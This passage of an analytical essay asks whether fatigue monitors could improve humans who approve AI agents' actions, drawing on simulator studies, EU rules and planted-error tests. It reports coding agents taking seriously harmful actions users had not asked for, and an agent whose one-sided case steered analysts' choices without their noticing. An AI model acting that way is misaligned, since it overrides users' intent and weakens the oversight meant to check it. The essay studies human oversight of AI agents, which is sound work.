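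The larger problem is that Aricò and colleagues compared the system only with having no aids. A less cluttered display might help a busy controller regardless of what switches it on. Turning on the aids whenever the sector held more than a set number of aircraft might have worked equally well, as might leaving them on throughout. The experiment shows that an EEG signal can control a display during realistic work, but not that the EEG contributed anything the traffic data couldn't.

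It also didn't measure missed errors. The performance score was an average of reaction times, and a faster sign-off isn't necessarily a better one. A similar system might hide the engineer's low-risk requests whenever her workload seemed high. That would help if she were overloaded, but it could also remove context she needed while tracing a suspicious script. Some of the same researchers later studied the opposite problem in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019), which concerns controllers who lose track of what a highly automated system is doing.

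Pan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection*, studied fatigue rather than workload. Controllers in a remote tower manage an airport from screens instead of a window. This study was also a simulation. Six instructors and 30 trainees wore eye-tracking glasses and an ECG sensor in two sessions of about an hour and a half, and rated their fatigue from 1 to 7 after each scenario. The researchers labelled every minute of the scenario with that rating, counted 1 to 3 as alert and 5 to 7 as fatigued, and dropped the 4s.

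The classifier was 83.5% accurate when the training and test data both included minutes from the same people, but only 59.4% accurate on people who were not in the training data, which is a familiar drop. In a separate test, using 30 minutes of data from each new person raised accuracy from 53.5% to 79.0%, which suggests that a short calibration could recover much of the loss.

But the figures aren't quite consistent. Only 157 of the 2,812 labelled minutes (5.6%) were fatigued, so a program that labelled every minute "alert" would be about 94% accurate. The test set was reportedly a fifth of the data, which would contain about 31 fatigued minutes and 531 alert ones, but the published rates match a test set of 93 and 180. If fatigue were as rare as it was in the simulator, three out of four of the classifier's warnings would be false.

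It is also unclear how good the labels were. Pan and colleagues support them by showing that eyelid closure differed greatly between alert and fatigued minutes. A difference that large would give eyelid closure alone an AUC of about 0.97, yet their classifier, which used eyelid closure and seven other eye measures, reached only 0.68. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the study is weak evidence about which signals reveal fatigue. Its proposal for introducing a monitor is more useful. The system would first run without affecting anyone's work, then give advice to a human supervisor, and only then become part of operations.

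### How little of the aviation research left the simulator

The US Army wants to know whether sensors could monitor helicopter crews. Duffy and Feltman reviewed 32 studies, most of them on driving or flying, and the great majority used simulators that don't move. They found only one study that monitored pilots in real flight, with ten aviation students in a four-seat aircraft. It reported 100% precision in separating high from low workload using EEG, but this result needs to be replicated with more pilots and tested on people outside the training data.

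Another study followed 20 emergency physicians on real helicopter rescues. Their heart rate measures didn't differ between the three missions of a day, although heart rate variability rose between the start of a mission and the landing at the scene. The physicians weren't flying, so these results aren't direct evidence about pilots. Duffy and Feltman conclude that nobody knows how well the sensors would work under a helicopter's vibration and extreme temperatures.

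All eight fatigue studies in the review used driving or train simulators, and most made people tired by depriving them of sleep. Sleep deprivation is a convenient way to produce strong fatigue, but most reviewers get tired in other ways. Even strong fatigue didn't always produce clear signals. In one experiment, 22 young adults stayed awake for 24 hours, and the usual measure of eyelid closure (PERCLOS) didn't change significantly, though they spent longer with their eyes fully shut.

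### Drowsiness warnings in vehicles

Vehicle makers have taken state monitoring much further into everyday use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the technical rules for drowsiness warnings in cars, buses, vans and lorries that can exceed 70 km/h. Seeing Machines' *Understanding Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) systems* explains that the requirement has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles since July 2024.

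The regulation uses the same nine-point sleepiness scale as the train study. The system must warn at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may warn at level 7. It must detect drowsiness mainly from how the person drives, and may use body signals only as a secondary input. A drowsy driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and the car wanders more within its lane. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, many production systems rely primarily on steering, often together with the length of the journey and the time of day.

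To get approval, a manufacturer tests the system on at least ten people, who rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. For each person, sensitivity is the number of drowsy episodes with a warning divided by the total number of drowsy episodes:

sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses)

The average must be above 40%, or 35% for tests on an open road. A manufacturer can instead show that the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. A system can therefore miss more than half of the drowsy episodes and still pass. The European Commission justifies the low standard by saying that the technology is immature and that the systems measure drowsiness indirectly.

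The scoring rules make the test even easier to pass. A warning counts as a hit if the driver's rating just before or after it is at least 7, but a missing warning counts as a miss only if the rating reaches 8. If the driver's next rating is below 7, the manufacturer excludes the episode as unreliable.

There is also no numerical limit on false alarms, only a general requirement to keep errors low. A system that warned everyone every few minutes would easily meet the sensitivity target. Drivers who tire of the warnings can switch them off until they next start the vehicle.

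If a system only just meets the standard, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the driver is alert. Suppose a driver is drowsy in 10 of 100 stretches of motorway, and the system catches four of them with no false alarms. The driver is still drowsy in six of the 96 stretches without a warning, so the absence of a warning lowers the chance of drowsiness only from 10% to about 6%. Similarly, a company could not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that its engineer was alert.

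Approval doesn't require any evidence that the warnings prevent crashes. Crash records are a poor guide to whether they do, because investigators can seldom confirm that a driver was drowsy. The European Commission estimates that fatigue is a factor in 10% to 25% of crashes in the EU. The American road safety institute IIHS cites an estimate that drowsiness kills about nine times as many people in the United States as official figures show. Because so many cases go unrecorded, a change in police reporting could easily be mistaken for an effect of the warnings.

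### Why near-sleep is easier to detect than shallow review

A driver at level 8 is fighting to stay awake, so her eyelids droop and her steering becomes erratic whatever road she is on. An engineer who skims a script, by contrast, sits upright with her eyes open and may be thinking hard about something else. The watch data in *Looks Fine to Me* suggested that her body may look just like that of someone reading carefully.

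Software can also measure driving performance continuously. A car should stay in its lane, so many small errors can be detected before a serious one. In review, the engineer makes only one click per request, and software can't tell whether that click was a mistake unless someone already knows the right answer.

Researchers can also tell fairly reliably when someone is nearly asleep. The driver can usually report it, and the EU rules let trained observers judge it from video instead. Researchers have no comparable way to identify shallow review. People who missed the silent faults in *Looks Fine to Me* were mostly confident that the code was correct, so they would have rated many of their bad reviews as good, and an observer watching them on video would only have seen that they were working.

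Whether a review is adequate depends on the request as well as on how sleepy the reviewer is, and readings from her body don't describe the request.

The EU's rules on driver distraction also start with the easier case. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023) requires vehicles to warn drivers who look away from the road for a long time. It doesn't cover cognitive distraction, in which a driver may face the road while thinking about something else, but further work on it is planned by July 2027. An engineer who looks over a prompt with her mind elsewhere is cognitively distracted.

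A drowsiness camera could still be worthwhile for engineers who approve requests through the night, since they can't check a script with their eyes closed. It would probably help much less on an afternoon shift. After an hour of demanding mental work, the train drivers in the simulator rated their sleepiness at 5.5 on average, and those on the real line at 3.3. A warning set to go off at a rating of 8 would not have gone off for most of them.

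## Approval records and planted errors, and how much a fatigue monitor could add

A company doesn't need a sensor to see what its engineer approved and how long she took, because the approval software records both. It can also plant known faults among the requests and measure what share she catches. In a test with more than a thousand people, participants caught so few dangerous commands, even early in a session, that a perfect fatigue monitor would have changed little. A monitor would help much more in a job where rested reviewers catch most faults and tired ones don't.

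### What approval rates and review times reveal

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

That may well be true, but an approval rate can't show it. If p is the share of requests that are bad, c the catch rate and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, then

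share refused = pc + (1 − p)f.

Suppose that 1 request in 200 is bad and the engineer refuses 3% of all requests. She could be catching every bad request and refusing 2.5% of the harmless ones, or catching no bad requests and refusing 3.0% of the harmless ones. Her approval rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether she catches bad requests. The comparison with plans doesn't show this either, because people can reject a safe plan just because they wanted something else.

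Many requests also never reach a reviewer, so a fatigue monitor can't help with them. As of June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any shell command without asking, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harmful actions do get past manual approval, then, but the 6.3% isn't a miss rate, because it leaves out harmful actions that users refused and covers only flagged sessions.

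A very short review time is more informative, because the engineer can't read a forty-word prompt in half a second. A long one is weaker evidence that she read it, since she may have been on the phone. A company could use short review times to find approvals that need a second look. Forcing her to wait ten seconds before approving might not help, because she could let the time pass without reading the prompt. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a forced delay before answering did not stop people from missing rare targets.

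### One dangerous command among the prompts

For its planted-error test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). They stopped about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

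With so many testers, chance alone could have shifted the average by only about two percentage points. It is less certain how well the result applies to real work. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The faults in *Looks Fine to Me* were much better hidden, yet the programmers caught 39% of them, probably because judging the code was part of their task.

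Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the figures in an announcement that it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, and poor results for human reviewers support that decision.

Fatigue or habit could equally have caused the fall from 17% to 5%. A tester who has approved 50 harmless prompts has learned to expect harmless prompts. In a related pattern, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Testers may also have hurried towards the end to finish.

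Some of the decline may come from differences between testers. Someone who approves prompts without reading them gets through more in an hour, so if the dangerous command appeared at about the same time in every session, careless testers would be over-represented among those who had already seen 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the command, or how many testers were in the early and late groups.

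A follow-up experiment could separate fatigue from habit. After 50 prompts, half the testers would rest for 15 minutes while the other half did demanding work without any prompts. Everyone would then get one dangerous command. If fatigue were the cause, more of the rested testers should catch it. If both groups did equally badly, habit would be the more likely explanation.

### Deference without any sign of fatigue

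People also go along with an AI for reasons that have little to do with their bodily state. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. With a coding agent's help, each analysed data on an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand the programme or end it.

The analysts made four decisions on which competent people could disagree. One was whether to measure crops per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made an honest case for that option to the analysts, who didn't know about the coin.

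They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would match the coin half the time, so the result is what one would expect if analysts simply followed it in 72% of decisions and ignored it in the other 28%:

0.72 × 100% + 0.28 × 50% = 86%.

When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

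The researchers didn't measure the analysts' bodily state, so some may have been tired. But other causes seem enough to explain the result. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent also seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An early, one-sided argument can persuade an alert person, especially one who has not yet formed an opinion.

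Some deference may also be reasonable. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of analyses done without the AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. An analyst who has found the agent competent at coding has some reason to trust its judgement on other matters.

Expertise may affect deference too. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and examined the agent's work. Expertise doesn't change over an afternoon, so a monitor that compared a reviewer with her rested baseline would not detect its effect.

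The trial is limited evidence about sign-off because the agent was instructed to argue for one side, the data were synthetic, and neither option was wrong, so there was no error to catch. But it does suggest how a company could test reviewers on judgement calls, where it can't plant an error. The company could randomly vary what the agent recommends and see how often the reviewer's decision changes with it.

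### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used planted errors as a routine test. Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, a message tells the security officer that the threat was a projection if they detect it, or that they missed it if they don't respond in time. The system also tells an officer who raises an alarm over an ordinary bag that it contained no projected threat.

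Many countries require the system. At many airports under EU rules, officers whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Catch rates are typically between 80% and 90%, and the airport in that study averaged 88%.

The officers' 88% catch rate is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Finding threats is their whole job, and they train for it, meet planted threats regularly and learn at once whether they were right. A coder who gets a permission prompt is usually trying to finish something else. The comparison suggests that low catch rates aren't inevitable, but the tasks are so different that nobody should expect software companies to reach 88% by copying the method.

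The 88% probably also overstates how many real threats officers would catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of these images, and 34% looked unrealistic. Some showed a weapon in an impossible position, such as a bomb that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as at the top of a small purse. Of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore consider the score better for comparing officers than for estimating real detection rates. Planted commands could have the same weakness if reviewers learned to recognise a fake server name that a company often reused.

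Planted errors can also improve detection, which complicates their use as a measurement. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms didn't increase noticeably.

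In a later experiment with two kinds of target, people improved more on the kind that the extra displays showed more often. Eye tracking suggested that people looked more readily at shapes resembling the planted target but did not inspect more of the display. So if a company planted only password leaks, its engineer might get better at spotting them but still approve a command that deletes the customer database. To be useful, planted errors would have to cover the kinds of harm the company fears most, and change as the agent changes.

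### How much a monitor could add

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a fatigue monitor could add, under four assumptions.

- Reviewers are in a poor state for 28% of requests and in a good state for 72%.
- They catch 5% of bad requests in the poor state and 17% in the good state.
- Bad requests are equally common in both states.
- A fresh reviewer is always in the good state, and so catches 17%.

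Anthropic did not measure workload or fatigue. The 5% and 17% are its late and early catch rates, and 28% is the share of reviews at the late rate that brings the average to 13.6%. The calculation assumes a body sensor could detect the whole decline, which favors the monitor.

If a perfect monitor moved every review from a reviewer in a poor state to a fresh one, the catch rate would rise from 13.6% to 17%, and 830 of every 1,000 bad requests would still get through.

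A real monitor makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 70% of the reviews done in a poor state (its sensitivity) and marks 70% of those done in a good state as fit (its specificity). Workload classifiers often reach about this accuracy on people they weren't trained on. Of the engineer's 200 requests that afternoon, she would handle 56 in a poor state and 144 in a good one.

| Monitor's verdict | Poor state | Good state | Total | Catch rate |
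|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39 | 43 | 82 | 11.3% |
| Fit | 17 | 101 | 118 | 15.3% |

The "fit" label hardly changes what the company should believe about a particular approval. If 1 request in 200 is bad, an approved request has a 1 in 236 chance of being bad when the monitor marked the reviewer as fit, and a 1 in 225 chance when it flagged her. Without review, the chance would be 1 in 200. The difference between the two verdicts is too small to justify treating only the "fit" approvals as meaningful.

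More than half of the 82 flags would also be false alarms. Over an eight-hour shift, a monitor that gave a new verdict every minute would raise about 104 false alarms and 94 correct ones. At the same accuracy, a monitor that gave a verdict every half hour would raise three or four false alarms and about three correct ones. That is easier to tolerate, but each verdict can then cover dozens of approvals.

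If every flagged review went to a fresh reviewer, the overall catch rate would reach 16.0%. The gain follows a simple rule:

gain = share of reviews in a poor state × sensitivity × (good catch rate − poor catch rate)

Here the gain is 0.28 × 0.70 × 12 points, or about 2.4 points. False alarms take up the second reviewer's time but don't reduce the gain, because they only move work from one reviewer in a good state to another.

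A monitor is more valuable if reviewers are in a poor state more often or if their state has a bigger effect on how many errors they catch. The table varies both. Its last two rows use the invented catch rates of 90% and 45% from the engineer's example at the start.

| Share in poor state | Catch rate, good and poor | No monitor | 70% monitor | Perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 17% and 5% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 17.0% |
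| 60% | 17% and 5% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 17.0% |
| 28% | 90% and 45% | 77.4% | 86.2% | 90.0% |
| 60% | 90% and 45% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.0% |

The imperfect monitor prevents almost four in ten of the misses in the third row, but fewer than three in a hundred in the first. A monitor can at best bring a tired reviewer back to her rested standard, so a company whose reviewers catch few errors even when rested should first find out why. The prompts may be unclear, for instance, or there may be too many of them.

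The automated check in Anthropic's announcement stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands and let through only six of the 143 that testers had caught. No fatigue monitor could have come close to that improvement over the testers' own results, though the comparison is incomplete because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have stopped in the test.

Counting the prompts a reviewer has answered is a cheaper alternative to using a sensor. In Anthropic's test, having already answered 50 prompts was the known sign of a poor catch rate, and software can count prompts without error. Body signals would be worth collecting only if they predicted misses better than that count, the time of day and the reviewer's response times combined. A trial that compared a monitor with nothing could make it look useful even if its readings only reflected the time of day.

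### How many planted errors a company would need

Before buying a monitor, a company might want to know whether its own reviewers do worse when tired. Suppose their true catch rates are 17% in a good state (g) and 5% in a poor one (b), with an average of m = 11%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of planted errors needed in each state is

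n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(g(1 − g) + b(1 − b))]² / (g − b)².

This gives about 106 planted errors in each state, or 212 in all. If the company plants them at random moments and only 28% of reviews fall in the poor state, it needs about 379 in total to get 106 in that state. At one per afternoon, testing one engineer would take a year and a half. Ten engineers together could reach that total in about eight weeks, but the result would describe the team and might not be true of any particular member.

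The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Anthropic's design came close to meeting this assumption because each tester saw only one dangerous command. An engineer who misses a fake password leak on Monday and learns about it will be watching for another on Tuesday, so 106 similar faults given to the same person provide less information than 106 independent results would.

Checking the monitor itself is harder, because its mistakes shrink the difference in catch rates between flagged and fit reviews. The company would need about 1,130 planted errors in each group to distinguish the 11.3% catch rate of flagged reviews from the 15.3% rate of fit ones. A supplier's test with ten volunteers and a few dozen planted errors would be very weak evidence that the monitor works. Larger differences, which are the most worth acting on, are easier to detect. With catch rates of 90% and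 45%, about 16 planted errors in each state would be enough.

Small numbers also make it hard to judge individuals. If the engineer gets five planted errors in a week and has a true catch rate of 17%, she has a 39% chance of catching none. A company that took this as proof of exhaustion would often be wrong. Airports collect results for longer before they act. Becker and colleagues describe a system in which officers must retrain if their performance over a month falls below the standard.

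### Blocking approvals, prompting breaks and choosing rechecks

A monitor's score could trigger three different responses, and mistakes don't cost the same in each.

The most drastic of the three options is to block approvals while the monitor flags the reviewer, so that requests wait or go to somebody else. Only this option can stop a bad request before it does damage, but during the engineer's afternoon it would take 82 decisions out of her hands, 43 of them wrongly. The company would need a second reviewer for about two-fifths of her work. Under the first set of assumptions, blocking raises the catch rate by 2.4 points.

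Prompting a break takes up much less time. Three or four unnecessary ten-minute breaks would use 30 to 40 minutes of a shift. But a break helps only if it restores the engineer's catch rate, and the evidence for that is mixed. EU rules limit airport officers to 20 minutes of continuous screening as a precaution. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested officers on an hour of simulated screening, with one group taking a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other working straight through. Detection didn't decline in either group, and the breaks made no difference to it.

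Results from real work conflict on whether people catch less as time passes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of planted threat images in which the catch rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes of screening under high workload, then fell faster as the shift went on. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that specialists who read breast scans mostly improved as they went along. It suggests this may be because the scans stay on the screen, readers can take as long as they need, and they care about finding disease. Approval prompts also stay on the screen, but not everyone who answers them is as motivated.

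A company could test whether breaks work by giving them to a random half of the reviewers whom the monitor flags, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches afterwards. If habit is the main problem, a change of task or a few planted errors with feedback might help more than rest.

The third possibility is to use the scores afterwards to decide which approvals a second person should recheck. This doesn't interrupt the engineer or take any of her time. Suppose the second reviewer rechecks the 82 flagged approvals, catches 17% of the errors the engineer missed, and isn't more likely to overlook the same things she did. The combined catch rate rises to 19.9%, which is higher than with blocking. But rechecking 82 approvals picked at random would raise it to 19.7%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the second review rather than the monitor.

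This is because even a reviewer in a good state misses 83% of bad requests here, so the misses are spread over the whole afternoon. If reviewers caught 90% of bad requests in a good state and 45% in a bad one, the flagged two-fifths of the reviews would contain 57% of the misses, clearly more than the 40% expected from choosing reviews at random.

Choosing rechecks by what the request does may work better still. Suppose 20 of the 200 requests touch passwords or contact an outside server, and 80% of bad requests are of this kind. Rechecking those 20 would cover 80% of the bad requests she missed, with a quarter of the work. The monitor's score could still help decide which of the 20 to look at first.

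Rechecks suit work that the company can undo, such as code it hasn't released yet. For other requests, they may come too late. If the engineer approves copying the password file at 3:40 and a colleague discovers the mistake at 6:00, the passwords are already on the outside server, and the company can only change them.

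## Legal limits on monitoring reviewers, and how monitoring changes behaviour

The EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to measure their reviewers' fatigue, and it bans some of the measurements a company might want to make. Data protection law restricts many of the others. Reviewers also react to being measured, which can change the readings without changing how well they check AI outputs.

### What the AI Act asks of oversight

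The Act's duties on human oversight apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and grading students. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. A radiologist's scan tool would normally be high-risk, but the engineer's coding agent usually wouldn't be, so her company would have no duties towards her under these rules.

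Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support".

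Neither article mentions fatigue or any measurement of the overseer's body. "Necessary support" could reasonably include breaks and a manageable number of cases, but Article 26 doesn't define it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. The same objection applies to fatigue, because a provider can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a morning.

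These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as in development.

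A state monitor could itself be a high-risk system. Annex III includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, so a monitor that took approvals away from the engineer would probably qualify. Once the rules apply, her company would have to inform her and her workers' representatives before using it. The company would also have to appoint someone to oversee the monitor, who could also get tired.

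### Which scores count as emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers the engineer's company whether or not her coding agent is high-risk. Large companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

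The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban as covering inferences about emotions or intentions from biometric data, including EEG, ECG, heartbeats, eye tracking and typing patterns. But Recital 18 of the Act, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read it, excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue", and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

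| Score | Probable position under the ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Outside it | Recital 18 calls fatigue a physical state |
| Workload | Outside it, if the score reflects only mental effort | Mental effort isn't an emotion in the ordinary sense |
| Stress | Banned in most offices | The guidelines reject general stress monitoring at work |
| Engagement or boredom | Banned in most offices | The guidelines treat boredom and interest as matters of emotion recognition |

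These are predictions, because the guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

A fatigue score is the safest of the four, especially if it measures drowsiness. Mental fatigue is a less clear case because it includes being less willing to make an effort. A monitor designed to distinguish whether the engineer was tired or had stopped caring would be estimating more than a physical state.

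The legal status of a workload score may depend on the labels used to train its classifier. One of the six scales in the NASA-TLX questionnaire measures frustration, which is hard to describe as anything but an emotion, so a classifier trained on the overall NASA-TLX score learns partly to detect frustration. A classifier trained on the difficulty of an n-back memory task has this problem less directly, if at all.

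Stress monitoring would have to rely on the exception for medical or safety reasons. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that the Commission interprets this exception narrowly, so systems for detecting burnout or depression at work remain prohibited. The Commission's guidelines also interpret "safety" as protecting life and health, not property. Preventing an aircraft collision could therefore qualify, but preventing the theft of a password file normally wouldn't.

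The ban causes the most trouble for engagement scores, because the engineer's company most wants to know whether she has stopped paying attention. The guidelines mention monitoring employees' boredom as a use of emotion recognition, and say that schools and universities may not use such systems to infer students' interest and attention. The same article covers workplaces, so a similar score for employees would be risky.

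However, the guidelines do allow exam software to track where a student is looking, provided that it doesn't infer emotions. By the same reasoning, a company could probably record that the engineer never looked at the line that sends off the passwords, but not infer from her eye movements that she was bored. The record of where she looked is arguably more useful for judging her sign-off than an inference about boredom, because it concerns a particular request. It wouldn't show whether she understood the lines she did look at.

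Renaming the score is unlikely to get a supplier round the ban on inferring emotions. The engagement index and the theta/alpha ratio can come from the same electrodes, and a supplier might be tempted to call both "workload". The guidelines warn against avoiding the ban by describing an emotion as an "attitude". A footnote also suggests that, when a supplier puts a product on the market, it may be enough for the ban to apply that the technology can infer emotions.

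The guidelines do allow call centres to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, as long as the results don't reach the human resources department or affect the working relationship. An engineer could perhaps use an engagement score in this way to learn when her attention drifts, but her company couldn't use it to restrict her approvals or change her shifts.

The European Commission's *Recital 44* page lists limited reliability and a lack of specificity among the reasons for concern about emotion recognition, and the recital also mentions poor generalisation. Fatigue monitors have the same weaknesses, so the legal distinction between fatigue and emotion doesn't reflect a difference in accuracy. A fatigue score may be legal but too unreliable to use.

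### Health data, consent and neural data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a fatigue score even if the AI Act's ban doesn't. The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal something about a person's health. An ECG can reveal an irregular heartbeat, so a company that stored ECG recordings would struggle to argue that they weren't health data. A single fatigue score is less clearly health data, but months of scores might point to a sleep disorder.

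The GDPR can also give biometric data special protection, but it defines such data more narrowly than the AI Act does. The European Commission notes that the GDPR's definition covers only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The special protection applies only if a company uses the data to uniquely identify someone. A company that used EEG only to estimate fatigue could therefore be handling biometric data under the AI Act without triggering the GDPR's special rules on biometrics.

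Explicit consent is one legal ground for using health data, but it must be freely given. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer freely. An engineer who expects to lose well-paid night shifts if she won't wear a chest strap has little real choice. Employment law and occupational medicine provide other grounds, but these suit a company doctor checking whether night staff are fit for work better than a manager deciding which approvals to recheck.

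The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need for their purpose. If approval records, such as prompt counts and review times, predict missed errors as well as a chest strap does, a company will find it hard to justify the strap under this rule. National law can add further conditions, as in Germany, where works councils have a say over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

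In the United States, California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana passed laws on neural data in 2024 and 2025, but these laws give many reviewers little protection. The privacy laws that Colorado and Connecticut amended don't cover people acting as employees. California's law does cover them, but it mainly lets people limit certain uses of sensitive data and doesn't generally require an employer to get consent first.

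California's definition of neural data covers measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system and excludes information inferred from non-neural data. An EEG headset produces neural data, but a camera that estimates workload from pupil size probably doesn't, so the same workload score could have different legal protection depending on the sensor. Federal disability law may matter more because an ECG or EEG could count as a medical examination, which employers can require of current staff only when it is job-related and necessary for the business.

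### What the EU's data protection supervisor recommends

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) starts from Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight and recommends ways for organisations to meet them. The recommendations concern working conditions, training and system design, and don't include body sensors.

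The paper calls for stable contracts, fair wages, healthy working hours and enough time for each review, and says reviewers must be able to override a system without fearing the consequences. From 2014 to 2019, public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and their advisers could formally change its decisions. But the advisers had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A workload monitor might have detected that the advisers had too much work, but the managers' instructions would have made their approvals meaningless even with a light workload.

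To keep reviewers attentive, the EDPS suggests having a second person check important decisions. That person can review the first decision or make their own without seeing it. Making a separate decision probably protects better against automation bias, because one reviewer's approval can't influence the other. The EDPS also recommends "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies or quick questions about the current situation, and gives the planted threats in airport screening as an example. These checkpoints directly test a reviewer's grasp of the work and produce data on her readiness without measuring her body.

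The paper supports most of its advice with examples and doesn't measure how much each change would raise the catch rate. Shorter shifts might do little for a reviewer whose main problem is habit. But enough time and the freedom to refuse are worth providing whether or not she is tired, while the value of a fatigue monitor depends on whether she is.

### Whether employees accept monitoring

Employees seem more willing to accept monitoring when its purpose is safety. In *Employee acceptance of wearable technology in the workplace*, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,273 employed adults and found that safety uses got the most support. People were also more willing to use a device if they believed it would work and if their employer took safety seriously. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of Americans opposed employers using AI to track workers' movements, but more supported (43%)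 than opposed (34%) using it to monitor how people drive for work.

These surveys didn't cover sensors for people who approve AI outputs, and saying yes in a survey is easier than wearing a chest strap every afternoon.

Voluntary monitoring may also mostly cover the reviewers who need it least, because someone who sleeps badly, has a heart condition or expects a poor score has more reason to decline than a colleague who feels fine. Making monitoring compulsory would solve this problem, but consent could then no longer be the legal basis.

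### How being watched changes the signal

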